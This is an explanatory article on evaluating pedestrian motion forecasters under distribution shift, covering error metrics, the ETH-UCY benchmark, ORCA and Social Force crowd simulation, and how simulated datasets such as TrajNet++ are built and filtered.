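# Testing motion forecasters with simulated crowds whose behaviour is changed on purpose

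## The forecasting task and the kinds of distribution shift

Motion forecasting is the task of predicting where people or vehicles will be over the next few seconds from where they have just been. Self-driving cars and delivery robots need these predictions to plan paths that avoid collisions. Most current forecasters are neural networks trained on recorded trajectories. They tend to do well on data that resemble their training data and worse on other data. This is a problem because pedestrians' habits differ from place to place, and researchers have measured few of those habits. One way to study the problem is to simulate a crowd, change a single behavioural setting, and measure how the forecaster's error changes.

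### Eight steps in, twelve steps out

For example, a camera above the entrance of a university building might record the positions of six people on the ground, in metres, every 0.4 seconds. A forecaster gets the last 8 positions of all six people (3.2 seconds) and has to predict the next 12 for each of them (4.8 seconds). At a walking pace of 1.25 metres per second, the past positions cover about 4 metres and the predicted ones about 6. The forecaster gets everyone's past positions because people affect each other's paths, as when two of them are heading straight for each other and at least one has to step aside.

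The 8-and-12 format is an old convention by the field's standards. *Social GAN* (2018) introduced a forecaster that generates several possible futures per person, and it used this format. *Social Graph Mamba* (2026), a forecaster built on a different kind of network, uses it too.

Researchers score the output with two distances. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all predicted steps and all people. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only. For $N$ people and $P$ predicted steps, with $y_{i,k}$ the true position of person $i$ at step $k$ and $\hat{y}_{i,k}$ the predicted one:

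$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N P}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{P} \lVert \hat{y}_{i,k} - y_{i,k} \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{y}_{i,P} - y_{i,P} \rVert$$

In a toy case with three time steps, a person walks straight ahead through (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (1.5, 0), in metres. The forecaster predicts (0.5, 0.1), (1.0, 0.3) and (1.1, 0.3), a path that drifts left and then nearly stops. The first two errors are 0.1 and 0.3 metres. The third prediction is 0.4 metres short and 0.3 metres to the side, so its error is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$ metres. The ADE is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3 metres and the FDE is 0.5 metres. Both metrics ignore the direction of the error, so a predicted path that passes 0.3 metres too far from a neighbour scores the same as one that passes 0.3 metres too close.

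Many forecasters output a set of candidate futures, often 20 per person, and their developers report the error of the candidate closest to the truth. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) repeats an existing criticism that this practice measures the best sample, which a robot can't identify in advance, and leaves out how good the predictions are on average. Best-of-20 errors are much lower than single-prediction errors, so published figures of the two kinds shouldn't be compared with each other.

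### What pooling the recordings hides

The ordinary way to train a forecaster is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer gathers every training example into one set $D$, where each example pairs an observed past $x$ with the true future $y$, and adjusts the model $f$ to make its average loss over the whole set as small as possible:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x),\, y\big)$$

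The loss $L$ is usually something like squared distance, and it does not depend on where an example came from. But training data for this task typically come from several environments. An environment (or domain) is a set of trajectories recorded at one place or produced under one setting. In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021) object to the common practice of merging environments, arguing that it discards information about which correlations are stable.

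Suppose that people who meet head-on step 0.4 metres to the right at site A and 0.4 metres to the left at site B, and that nothing in the observed past identifies the site. With equal amounts of data from both, the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the two, which is no sidestep at all. The model then predicts that people will walk straight into each other, which nobody does at either site. If three quarters of the data come from A, the best pooled prediction is a step of 0.2 metres to the right. That is wrong by 0.2 metres at A and 0.6 metres at B, but the average error of 0.3 metres doesn't show that the error is three times as large at B.

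Pooling also makes it harder to tell which cues are reliable. If a cue correlates with an upcoming turn at three sites but is unrelated to it at a fourth, it looks moderately useful in the merged data, so ERM will use it. Keeping the four sites' data separate could show that the cue fails at the fourth.

### The usual real benchmark

Most of this work uses the same small body of footage, the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, which researchers treat as one benchmark called ETH-UCY. Two of its five parts were recorded in Zurich and three in Nicosia, according to *STRIDE* (2026), a work on scoring computer-generated crowds. *Social GAN* describes them as five sets from four scenes, since two show the same shopping street, and counts 1,536 pedestrians. That total is often repeated, but *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 650 trajectories for ETH and 786 for UCY, or 1,436 altogether.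 By its figures, the footage lasts about 41 minutes. The survey *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) still ranks this small dataset among the essential benchmarks for comparing studies.

The standard protocol is leave-one-out, which means training on four scenes, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each scene has been tested. Every test scene is therefore unfamiliar, and the results differ a lot between scenes. The table compares two old methods, using errors from *Predicting Human Trajectories by Learning and Matching Patterns* (2021). One extends a straight line through each person's past positions. The other is Social LSTM, an early neural forecaster that shares information between neighbours.

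| Scene | Place | Straight line, ADE (m) | Social LSTM, ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | University building entrance, Zurich | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| Hotel | Hotel sidewalk with tram stop, Zurich | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Univ | University campus, Nicosia | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Zara1 | Shopping street, Nicosia | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Zara2 | Shopping street, Nicosia | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The network has a lower error than straight-line extrapolation in four scenes, but twice the error at Hotel. Its average error over the five scenes is lower, 0.72 against 0.79, so the Hotel result isn't visible from the average alone. The errors of newer models still vary between scenes. One forecaster in *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an ADE of 0.95 metres at ETH and 0.37 at Zara2.

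A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data, and ETH-UCY contains some. *Stochastic trajectory prediction with social graph network* (2019) reports an average of 18.0 pedestrians per scene in UCY and 5.9 in ETH. In *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compared the training and test data in the split that holds out Univ. They found clear differences in how many neighbours people had and how often they walked in parallel, met or gathered. Their example training scene is a street, while the test scene is a more crowded public square.

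Researchers handle this shift differently depending on what they are studying. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) examines whether a forecaster's confidence estimates are accurate, and it trains on 70% of each recording and tests on the rest to avoid shift. In *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN with Hierarchical Envelope Adversarial Domain*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead treat each scene as its own domain. They train on one scene at a time and test on each of the other four, which gives 20 transfer tasks.

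Errors also grow when forecasters are tested on footage from outside the benchmark. Marpally and colleagues took five forecasters trained on ETH-UCY and ran them on new overhead footage from Singapore, Japan, the United States and Germany. The ADE of the most recent one, MoFlow, rose from 0.21 metres on held-out ETH-UCY scenes to 0.31 on the new footage, taking the best of 20 samples in both cases. The new footage includes many people standing still, who are easy to predict, and the error on moving people alone was 0.54. Some of the increase may be only because motion in a museum or on a busy campus is harder to forecast. Training the same forecasters on the new sites would help to separate the effect of this difficulty from that of distribution shift.

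### When the right answer changes and when it doesn't

Different kinds of distribution shift call for opposite treatment, as the framework of Liu and colleagues illustrates. It sorts the hidden variables behind a trajectory into three groups. Physical laws such as inertia apply to everyone everywhere, and a forecaster should learn them once. Motion styles, such as which side people pass on and how much distance they keep, are local. Spurious features correlate with future movement without causing it.

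Passing side is the clearest case of a style. Marpally and colleagues took pairs of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other and noted in which direction the other person was at the closest point. In Germany and the United States people mostly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, though less clearly so in narrow corridors. If two people are walking towards each other, still several metres apart, and their tracks for the past 3.2 seconds (8 steps) are identical in Bonn and in Singapore, the best prediction is a sidestep to the right in Bonn and probably one to the left in Singapore. This is a style shift, because the same input has a different correct output. Liu and colleagues point out that a short past may hold too little information about the style, for instance before anyone has interacted. Here the 8 steps are the same in both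 cities, so the forecaster needs other footage from the same place.

Their main example of a spurious shift is measurement noise. People in a crowd block the camera's view of one another, which makes the recorded positions jittery, and they also swerve more. Jitter and curved paths therefore occur together, and a model can learn to treat jitter as a sign that someone is about to turn. If the operator then updates the tracking software, the jitter changes and so do the model's predictions, even though the pedestrians walk as they did before and the correct predictions are the same.

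Spurious cues can also come from the scene rather than the sensor. Chen and colleagues describe training footage in which many people turn left at a crossroads. A model may learn to associate crossroads with left turns, then predict wrongly at another crossroads where people turn right. This kind of spurious cue looks a bit like a local habit, and telling the two apart takes a causal judgement. In this example, people turn left because of where they are going, not because of the crossroads itself.

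A good forecaster should ignore the noise level but use the passing side, which is hard to achieve with a single remedy. A training method that penalises every feature whose link with the future varies between sites will suppress the noise cue, but it will also tend to suppress the passing side, since that varies too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own penalty has this drawback. They consider spurious shifts more dangerous because these can produce catastrophic errors, whereas a model with the wrong style should still output physically plausible paths. That seems right, but a plausible forecast that puts an oncoming pedestrian on the wrong side could still cause a robot to plan badly.

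The groups are less clearly separated than the scheme suggests. *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) builds on the same idea but places social norms, including how closely people walk to one another, among the features that stay the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues treat this distance as a style. In practice, its classification depends on the choice of environments. If the training sets differ in how much distance people keep, then distance is a varying feature, regardless of how a diagram labels it.

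### Why simulate

To test a forecaster against a style shift, a researcher needs two environments that differ in style and needs to know how much they differ. Recordings rarely provide either. Liu and colleagues say they used synthetic data because the motion styles in existing real datasets are largely unknown; for example, nobody documented how much distance the shoppers in Nicosia preferred to keep.

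Even when differences between places have been measured, they can have several causes. Marpally and colleagues found that people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open spaces. They warn against attributing the remaining differences between countries to culture, because two corridors that both count as "wide" may differ in width. Comparisons of walking speed have the same problem. The Bonn footage is all outdoors, while one of the Japanese sites is a science museum where visitors slow down to look at exhibits. Moving a forecaster from one to the other changes the country, the purpose of the walk, the crowding and the physical setting. If the forecaster's error doubles, nobody can determine from the recordings which of these changes was responsible.

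A simulator can change how agents behave while keeping the starting layout, the number of agents and the perfect tracking the same. The researcher sets one number, such as the minimum separation distance between agents, generates thousands of trajectories, then changes the number and generates thousands more. The behaviour style is known exactly because the researcher chose the setting. Larger distances also produce wider detours, so the trajectories differ in more than one visible respect, but every difference results from that one setting. Liu and colleagues did this by varying separation distance in ORCA, a widely used rule for steering simulated agents around one another. The approach is also inexpensive, which is part of why *Social Graph Mamba* uses simulated crowds for its controlled comparisons.

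The drawback is that the simulated agents keep their distance because a formula makes them, so a forecaster that copes with a change in the formula may not cope with a change in how real people behave.

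## How a crowd simulator moves its agents, and what sets their style

A crowd simulator works in short time steps. At each step it reads every agent's position and velocity, computes a new velocity for each, and moves them all. Every agent has a preferred velocity, which points straight at its goal at a comfortable walking speed. An agent alone in an empty square would keep that velocity. Simulators differ mostly in the rule that changes it when other agents are in the way. According to *Algorithms for Microscopic Crowd Simulation*, a survey of work since 2010, adjusting velocity this way, called local navigation, is the most popular research area in simulators that model each person separately.

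The main experiments use ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), a rule that van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha set out in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011).

### How ORCA picks a velocity

ORCA treats each agent as a disc. Suppose agents A and B have positions $p_A$ and $p_B$, radii $r_A$ and $r_B$, and velocities $v_A$ and $v_B$. The calculation starts from the relative velocity $v_A - v_B$, which is how A moves as seen from B. Some relative velocities lead to a collision within the next $\tau$ seconds, where $\tau$ is a setting called the time horizon. Together they form the velocity obstacle:

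$$VO^{\tau}_{A|B} = \{\, v : \lVert t v - (p_B - p_A) \rVert < r_A + r_B \ \text{ for some } t \in [0, \tau] \,\}$$

On a plot of velocities, this is a cone that opens towards B, with a rounded cap in place of its tip. The tip is missing because a very slow approach would take longer than $\tau$ to end in a collision, so ORCA does not yet rule out those velocities.

If the current relative velocity lies inside the cone, the agents are on a collision course. ORCA then finds the smallest change $u$ that would move the relative velocity to the edge:

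$$u = \Big(\underset{v \,\in\, \partial VO^{\tau}_{A|B}}{\arg\min} \lVert v - (v_A - v_B) \rVert\Big) - (v_A - v_B)$$

Here $\partial VO$ is the boundary of the velocity obstacle. A has to supply half of this change and B the other half. For A, this means that its new velocity must lie in a half-plane, on the safe side of a straight line through $v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u$:

$$ORCA^{\tau}_{A|B} = \{\, v : (v - (v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u)) \cdot n \ge 0 \,\}$$

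The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points out of the cone. B gets the mirror image of this half-plane, with $-u$ in place of $u$. If the agents are not on a collision course, the same formula gives a looser half-plane that lets each agent use up half of the spare room.

A has one half-plane for each neighbour, plus a limit on its own speed. Among the velocities that satisfy all of these, it takes the one nearest to its preferred velocity:

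$$v_A^{\text{new}} = \underset{v}{\arg\min}\, \lVert v - v_A^{\text{pref}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to } v \in \bigcap_{B} ORCA^{\tau}_{A|B}, \ \ \lVert v \rVert \le v_A^{\max}$$

In a dense crowd the half-planes may have no velocity in common. ORCA then picks the velocity that makes the largest violation of any half-plane as small as possible, so agents can get closer together than you would expect from their settings.

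Splitting the change equally between A and B keeps their paths from zigzagging. If both made the full change, they would leave twice the necessary room. At the next step, each agent's preferred velocity would be free again, so both would turn back towards it and restore the collision course. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) describes ORCA's 2008 predecessor, Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles (RVO), as free of this oscillation on the assumption that every agent follows the same reasoning, which is not guaranteed for real pedestrians.

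### Two agents head-on

Take two agents of radius 0.3 metres whose centres are 6 metres apart. They walk straight at each other at 1 m/s, which is also their preferred speed. The relative speed $s$ is 2 m/s, the combined radius $R$ is 0.6 metres and the distance $d$ is 6 metres. The angle between the cone's axis and either of its sides has a sine of $R/d = 0.1$. Since the relative velocity lies exactly on the axis, its distance from either side is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ m/s. That is the length of $u$, and each agent supplies half:

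$$\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{2} = \frac{s R}{2 d} = \frac{2 \times 0.6}{2 \times 6} = 0.10 \ \text{m/s}$$

The change in velocity is perpendicular to the side of the cone, so it points mostly sideways and slightly backwards. Each agent turns by 5.7 degrees and slows from 1 m/s to 0.995 m/s. If both keep these velocities, their discs just touch as they pass three seconds later.

The simplest way to make agents keep more distance is to enlarge their discs. This is a reconstruction of Liu and colleagues' method, since their paper gives the minimum separation distances but not how they imposed them. If so, they added the separation distance to the combined radius in the formula and changed nothing else.

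| Added separation (m) | Combined radius (m) | Change per agent (m/s) | Turn (degrees) | New speed (m/s) | Sideways shift at passing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 5.7 | 0.995 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 0.993 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 10.6 | 0.983 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 13.5 | 0.972 | 0.68 |

This reconstruction could be wrong, because a programmer might instead add the full 0.5 metres to each agent's radius. The combined radius would then grow by 1 metre, and the change per agent would be 0.27 m/s rather than 0.18 m/s. The order of the settings would stay the same, but the distances in metres would mean something different.

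The formula holds only when the nearest part of the boundary is a side of the cone. For a head-on approach, this requires a time horizon of at least $d/s$, the time until the two centres would coincide, which is 3 seconds here. With a horizon of 2.9 seconds, the nearest part is the rounded cap, so the smallest change is to slow down without turning. Below 2.7 seconds, the collision of the two unpadded discs lies beyond the horizon, and the agents don't react yet. For agents approaching from far away, the cap is the nearest part at first. If they are perfectly aligned, they brake more and more and come to a halt facing each other, but a slight misalignment lets them slide off to the side.

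Perfect alignment also creates a tie, because the left and right sides of the cone are equally near. The formula doesn't determine which side to use, so the program's code has to break the tie. If both agents run the same code and it resolves ties to the right, each turns to its own right and they pass without trouble. Researchers can also make exact ties unlikely. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), a work on steering a robot through simulated people, adds small random offsets to the start and goal positions. If an offset puts B slightly to A's left, the right side of the cone is nearer and A veers right.

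Over many encounters with random offsets, ORCA agents should pass on the left about as often as on the right. Changing the separation distance doesn't affect this. The standard rule has no setting for a local habit of keeping to one side, so a researcher who wanted to simulate the difference in passing habits between Bonn and Singapore would have to add one.

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* also includes a set-up in which the simulated people can't detect the robot, so they never make their half of the change. In the head-on example, if B walks on regardless, A's first correction of 0.10 m/s leaves another 0.10 m/s to make up. A makes half of the remaining change at each later step, so its path bends gradually instead of turning once. Its total correction approaches the full 0.2 m/s after several steps, but by then the distance has shrunk and the required change has grown.

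### The other settings

A longer time horizon makes agents react earlier. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the two unpadded agents first detect a conflict when they are 10.6 metres apart with a horizon of 5 seconds, and 4.6 metres apart with a horizon of 2 seconds. Earlier corrections can be smaller. By the formula above, each agent must change its velocity by 0.10 m/s to avoid a collision from 6 metres away, and by 0.15 m/s from 4 metres away. A short horizon therefore produces paths that stay straight for longer and then bend more sharply.

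The neighbour range is the distance beyond which an agent ignores others, and it can cancel the effect of a long horizon. With a range of 3 metres and a horizon of 5 seconds, two agents ignore each other until they are 3 metres apart. Both must then change velocity by 0.20 m/s at once, which produces a visible kink of 11.5 degrees. A cap on the number of neighbours has a similar effect in crowds. If each agent considers only its five nearest neighbours, it ignores a sixth on a collision course until that agent becomes one of the five, and so corrects late.

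When both agents walk equally fast, doubling their preferred speed doubles the change in velocity but leaves the turning angle the same, because the angle depends only on the combined radius and the distance. Faster agents have less time to complete the turn, though, and they cover more ground in the 3.2 seconds that a forecaster observes. The maximum speed matters mainly when paths cross. An agent can speed up and pass ahead of another if its maximum is well above its preferred speed. Otherwise, it has to turn or slow down.

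Researchers can give every agent the same parameter values or vary them between agents. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* draws the ORCA parameters from a Gaussian distribution so that the simulated people behave differently from one another. Style-shift experiments instead need a value that is the same for every agent in an environment but differs between environments. Real crowds presumably vary both within and between environments.

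### Social Force, an older alternative

Force-based methods are among the four most popular families in the survey of crowd algorithms. The best-known example comes from Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, which treats walking as if forces acted on the pedestrian. These forces stand for motivations, such as wanting to reach a destination or feeling uncomfortable near a stranger. For pedestrian $a$, the preferred velocity $w_a$ changes according to

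$$\frac{d w_a}{dt} = \frac{v_a^0 e_a - v_a}{\tau_a} + \sum_b F_{ab} + \sum_W F_{aW} + \sum_i F_{ai} + \text{fluctuations}$$

The first term pulls the actual velocity $v_a$ back towards the desired speed $v_a^0$ in the desired direction $e_a$. The relaxation time $\tau_a$, which is unrelated to ORCA's horizon, sets how quickly the velocity adjusts. The three sums represent repulsion from other pedestrians $b$, repulsion from walls $W$, and attraction to friends or shop windows $i$. The last term adds random variation, which among other things breaks the tie when left and right are equally good. A further rule caps the actual speed, and the published simulations set this cap at 1.3 times the desired speed.

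In Helbing and Molnár's model, the repulsion between two pedestrians comes from a potential that falls off exponentially, $V(b) = 2.1\, e^{-b/0.3}$, in m²/s², with $b$ in metres. $b$ is an elliptical measure of distance, stretched in the other person's walking direction, so someone coming towards you counts as closer than someone walking away. The model also halves the influence of anything outside a 200-degree field of view, while ORCA's rule applies equally to neighbours in front and behind.

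In the same head-on encounter, an ORCA agent with a long enough horizon has already turned at 6 metres, while a Social Force pedestrian does practically nothing until the other person is very near, when the repulsion rises steeply. With the published values and both pedestrians walking at 1 m/s, the repulsion is less than a millionth of a metre per second squared at 6 metres, about 0.025 at 3 metres and about 0.23 at 2.5 metres. If the two are perfectly aligned, the repulsion points straight back, so only the random term can start a sidestep.

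The equation has no parameter for minimum separation distance, so the gap that people keep depends on the strength and range of the repulsion, the desired speed and the relaxation time together. Doubling the range constant from 0.3 to 0.6 metres makes the repulsion at 3 metres about nine times as strong, but it is hard to tell from that how much room people like. Helbing and Molnár remark that shorter relaxation times make pedestrians walk more aggressively. For example, a steady sideways push of 0.2 m/s² shifts the velocity by 0.1 m/s when the relaxation time is 0.5 seconds, but by only 0.05 m/s when it is 0.25 seconds, so the walker with the shorter relaxation time gives way half as much.

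Helbing and Molnár judged their model by crowd patterns. Their simulated pedestrians formed lanes in a busy walkway and took turns at a narrow door, as real ones do. Kothari and colleagues found that ORCA resembled real individual avoidance more closely than Social Force did, and they chose it for their synthetic data after matching its settings to recorded reactions. ORCA also suits style-shift experiments because one of its parameters has a fairly direct meaning in metres.

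### Which settings look like personality

In *Simulating Heterogeneous Crowd Behaviors Using Personality Trait Theory* (2011), Guy, Kim and colleagues showed viewers computer-generated crowds with different parameters and fitted a linear formula that uses the parameters to predict which personality traits viewers perceive. When agents had to cross a crowd, those with "aggressive" settings made the most progress and took the straightest paths. "Impulsive" agents moved fast but less directly, and "shy" agents turned aside more easily in response to others' movements. At a narrowing exit, several shy agents stayed back, which reduced the congestion.

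The formula itself appears in Bera, Randhavane and Manocha, in *Aggressive, Tense, or Shy?*, who apply it to RVO, the predecessor of ORCA. For shyness it reads

$$\text{Shy} = -0.04\,\frac{D - 15}{13.5} - 0.08\,\frac{K - 10}{49.5} + 0.02\,\frac{H - 30}{14.5} + 0.58\,\frac{r - 0.8}{0.85} - 0.88\,\frac{v - 1.4}{0.5}$$

where $D$ is the neighbour range, $K$ the maximum number of neighbours, $H$ the planning horizon, $r$ the radius and $v$ the preferred speed. There are five similar formulas for other traits. The table converts their weights into the effect of two concrete changes. An extra 0.25 metres of radius for every agent corresponds to an added separation distance of 0.5 metres in the reconstruction above.

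| Perceived trait | Radius 0.25 m larger | Preferred speed 0.1 m/s higher |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.12 | +0.20 |
| Assertive | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Shy | +0.17 | −0.18 |
| Active | −0.05 | +0.21 |
| Tense | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Impulsive | −0.07 | +0.05 |

A larger radius makes agents look shyer, but walking 0.1 m/s slower has almost the same effect on the shyness score, so a viewer who calls an agent shy may be responding to either. The planning horizon has little effect on any trait score (its largest weight is 0.13), even though it strongly affects when an agent turns.

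Bera and colleagues apply the formula to real pedestrians. They estimate the five settings from people's tracks in video, convert those settings into traits, and report 88.48% accuracy against human viewers' labels. This is evidence that the settings capture something people see in real walking, but not evidence about the pedestrians' actual personalities, which nobody measured.

*How the Ocean Personality Model Affects the Perception of Crowds* (Durupınar, Pelechano and colleagues, 2011) derived the settings of a different simulator, HiDAC, from five personality factors. Seventy participants watched 15 videos and rated how well adjectives such as "shy" or "rude" fitted the agents. Average ratings followed the settings closely for most adjectives, with a correlation of 0.945 for "shy" but only 0.199 for "changeable". These correlations use the average of all 70 answers, so they would be high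 even if individual viewers often disagreed. A later experiment, *Perception of Personality Traits in Crowds of Virtual Humans* (2022), found only a very subtle effect. Its participants perceived extraversion somewhat more when they interacted with the virtual crowd than when they just watched it.

HiDAC includes a preference for which side to pass on. Agents with low agreeableness or low conscientiousness choose left or right with equal probability, and the others tend more towards the right as those two traits increase. When Durupınar and colleagues sent two groups through each other, the agreeable and conscientious agents got past, while the disagreeable ones jammed in the middle. The disagreeable agents also pushed more and waited less, so the jam can't be attributed to the passing side alone.

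### Why one setting changes several things

HiDAC deliberately links several behaviours to a single personality trait. Raising an agent's extroversion shrinks its personal space from 0.8 metres to 0.5, increases its maximum walking speed and makes it more likely to push. If a forecaster failed on a crowd of extroverts, the researcher couldn't tell which of these changes had caused the failure. Changing ORCA's separation distance also alters the paths in several ways, even though it is a single number in a formula and the researcher can leave the preferred speed alone.

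In the head-on table, the turning angle more than doubles and the walking speed falls by about 2% when the added separation goes from zero to 0.8 metres. Larger discs also reach the horizon earlier, so at a closing speed of 2 m/s an extra 0.5 metres makes the agents react a quarter of a second sooner. None of these effects is large for two agents in open space, but they add up with more agents because each neighbour adds its own half-plane, which leaves less room for the preferred velocity.

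Some effects are abrupt. Suppose two people stand still with their centres 1.5 metres apart, and an agent's direct route runs midway between them, 0.75 metres from each. With an added separation of 0.1 metres, the agent needs 0.7 metres on either side, so it walks through. With 0.3 metres it needs 0.9, so it has to stop or go round, and its path may differ from the first by a metre or more. Something similar happens when several agents meet near one point. Kothari and colleagues point out that ORCA is then very sensitive to small differences at the start, so a slightly larger disc may also change which side agents pass each other on.

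An agent's observed past may already reveal its separation distance to a forecaster. Two steps (0.8 seconds) after the turn begins in the head-on example, an agent with no added separation has moved about 8 centimetres sideways, and one with 0.5 metres added has moved about 14. Simulated positions have no measurement error, so a network could learn to infer the separation distance from that difference, or from the slightly lower speed. Such a forecaster might adapt well within the simulator without having learned anything about personal space. A researcher could test which cue it uses by varying the preferred speed independently of the separation distance and checking whether the predicted gaps change with the speed. The researcher could also compare the distributions of speed, turning angle and reaction distance across environments before attributing a rise in error to separation alone.

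## Turning simulations into a trajectory dataset

A crowd simulator needs starting positions and goals to produce paths, and researchers usually discard some of those paths. Both the setup and the filtering affect what a forecaster can learn. Kothari and colleagues used the best-documented method for the simulated part of TrajNet++, their forecasting benchmark. Each simulation starts with 4 to 6 agents at random points on a circle of radius 10 metres, at least 2 metres apart. Each agent's goal is the point on the circle directly opposite its start.

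### Why a circle

Straight routes between opposite points on a circle all have the same length and pass through the centre. Agents with the same preferred speed would therefore reach it at the same moment, so each is on a collision course with all the others. Six agents form 15 such pairs. With random goals in an open square, many pairs would never come near each other, and much of the dataset would be people walking in straight lines.

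Conflicts begin well before the centre. If two agents start an angle $\theta$ apart on the circle, then by the time each is a distance $\rho$ from the centre, the distance between them is

$$2\rho \,\sin(\theta/2)$$

On a circle, the separation setting changes when and where conflicts occur as well as how wide the detours are. For two agents who start 2 metres apart on the TrajNet++ circle, $\sin(\theta/2)$ is 0.1. If each has a radius of 0.3 metres and the added separation is 0.1 metres, their combined radius is 0.7 metres. If they walked at 1 m/s and neither gave way, they would get too close after 6.5 seconds, 3.5 metres from the centre. With an added separation of 0.5 metres, this would happen after 4.5 seconds, 5.5 metres from the centre. If the time horizon is 5 seconds, the agents with the larger separation have to adjust at once, and those with the smaller separation only after 1.5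 seconds.

The size of the circle affects how much of the avoidance falls within a forecaster's observation window. For their style-shift data, Liu and colleagues cite the circle-crossing set-up of *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, which has a radius of 4 metres, but they don't state their own radius. If it was also 4 metres and the observation began at the start of the simulation, an agent walking at 1 m/s would be 0.8 metres from the centre when the 3.2-second observation ended, and much of the avoidance would already be visible. On the TrajNet++ circle, the same agent would still be 6.8 metres from the centre.

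Circle crossing leaves out a lot of ordinary walking. Agents rarely follow one another for long, and they never change destination, walk with a friend or go round a wall. Their goals are also unusually easy to guess, because each lies on the line from the starting point through the centre. Kothari and colleagues gave their forecasters the goal direction as an extra input on the simulated data, since ORCA uses it too. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) simulates five other layouts as well as circle crossing. People cross a room in the same direction as a robot, come towards it, cross its path from the sides, or walk to random goals, in one version with a new goal after each arrival.

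### Matching ORCA to real avoidance

Kothari and colleagues chose ORCA over Social Force and tuned its settings to match the reaction distance (how far apart people are when they start to give way) and reaction curvature (how sharply their paths then bend) in recorded encounters. Their evidence for the match is a figure that compares simulated paths with real ones. They report neither the chosen settings nor a numerical measure of fit, so it's hard to tell how close the match is or how often it fails.

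Even a perfect match to recordings of head-on encounters would leave some settings undetermined. Suppose that real people approaching each other at a closing speed of 2 m/s start to turn when they are 6 metres apart. ORCA reproduces this with a neighbour range of 6 metres and a time horizon of 3.5 seconds, but a horizon of 8 seconds gives exactly the same paths. The two horizons give different paths when an agent walks at 1 m/s towards someone who is standing still. With the 8-second horizon, the agent reacts at 6 metres. With the 3.5-second horizon and a combined radius of 0.6 metres, it doesn't react until 4.1 metres.

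Density raises a similar problem. Six agents on a circle of radius 10 metres have 52 square metres each on average, but if they all came within a metre of the centre, there would be almost two per square metre. Settings that fit sparse encounters may not fit the crowded middle. *Analysis and modelling of macroscopic and microscopic dynamics of a pedestrian cross-flow* (2021) uses a stricter procedure. It fits each of several pedestrian models at starting densities of 0.25 and 1.5 people per square metre, then evaluates the model at 2.5. A good result at the third density is better evidence than a good fit at the other two, because the model was not fitted at that density.

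Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested the circle layout with real people in *Investigation of Pedestrian Dynamics in Circle Antipode Experiments*. Groups of 8 to 64 students crossed circles of radius 5 and 10 metres as quickly as they could. Their paths had few abrupt changes, even in the largest groups, and they tended to detour to the right. They seemed to decide at the start whether to go through the middle or round it. In every set-up, the half of the walkers who took longer routes arrived slightly sooner on average, apparently because the middle was congested.

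ORCA has no such early decision, since an agent's preferred velocity always points straight at its goal. Xiao and colleagues tested two versions of Social Force against their 64-person experiment and found that the simulated routes were too short on average, which they attributed to the same lack of route planning. This probably matters less for TrajNet++, where crowds are small, since real groups of 8 took nearly the shortest routes.

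The choice of side is a more likely weakness, and a simulator could get it wrong even while matching the curvature of every turn. *A Spatial Deconstruction Behavioural Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (2022) compares several models with 64 real people on a 10-metre circle. One model reproduced the overall pattern of paths slightly better, which the paper attributes to what happens at the start, when people choose a side.

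Using several measures makes such mismatches easier to detect. A walker who goes halfway round a circle with a 10-metre radius covers 31.4 metres, and so does one who reaches the same point along an S-shaped path made of two semicircles with 5-metre radii. Xiao and colleagues distinguish these routes by the net area between the path and the straight line from start to finish. This area is 157 square metres for the first route and zero for the S, because the two halves of the S lie on opposite sides of the line and their areas cancel.

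Calibration is also less useful for a style-shift dataset than for a single simulated crowd. It produces one set of values, and the researcher then changes only the separation distance. But real people who like more room may also give way earlier, and a fit to one population can't show how the two habits are related. Most of the styles in the dataset are therefore uncalibrated, even if the starting values were carefully calibrated.

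### Choosing which scenes to keep

Kothari and colleagues kept only the simulated scenes that their rules classify as interacting. The rules concern the primary pedestrian, whose future the forecaster has to predict. If this person moves less than a metre in total, the scene is static. If an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating recent motion, predicts the final position to within 0.5 metres, the scene is linear. Any other scene counts as interacting if it meets one of several conditions, for instance if a neighbour is within 5 metres of the primary pedestrian and within 15 degrees of straight ahead.

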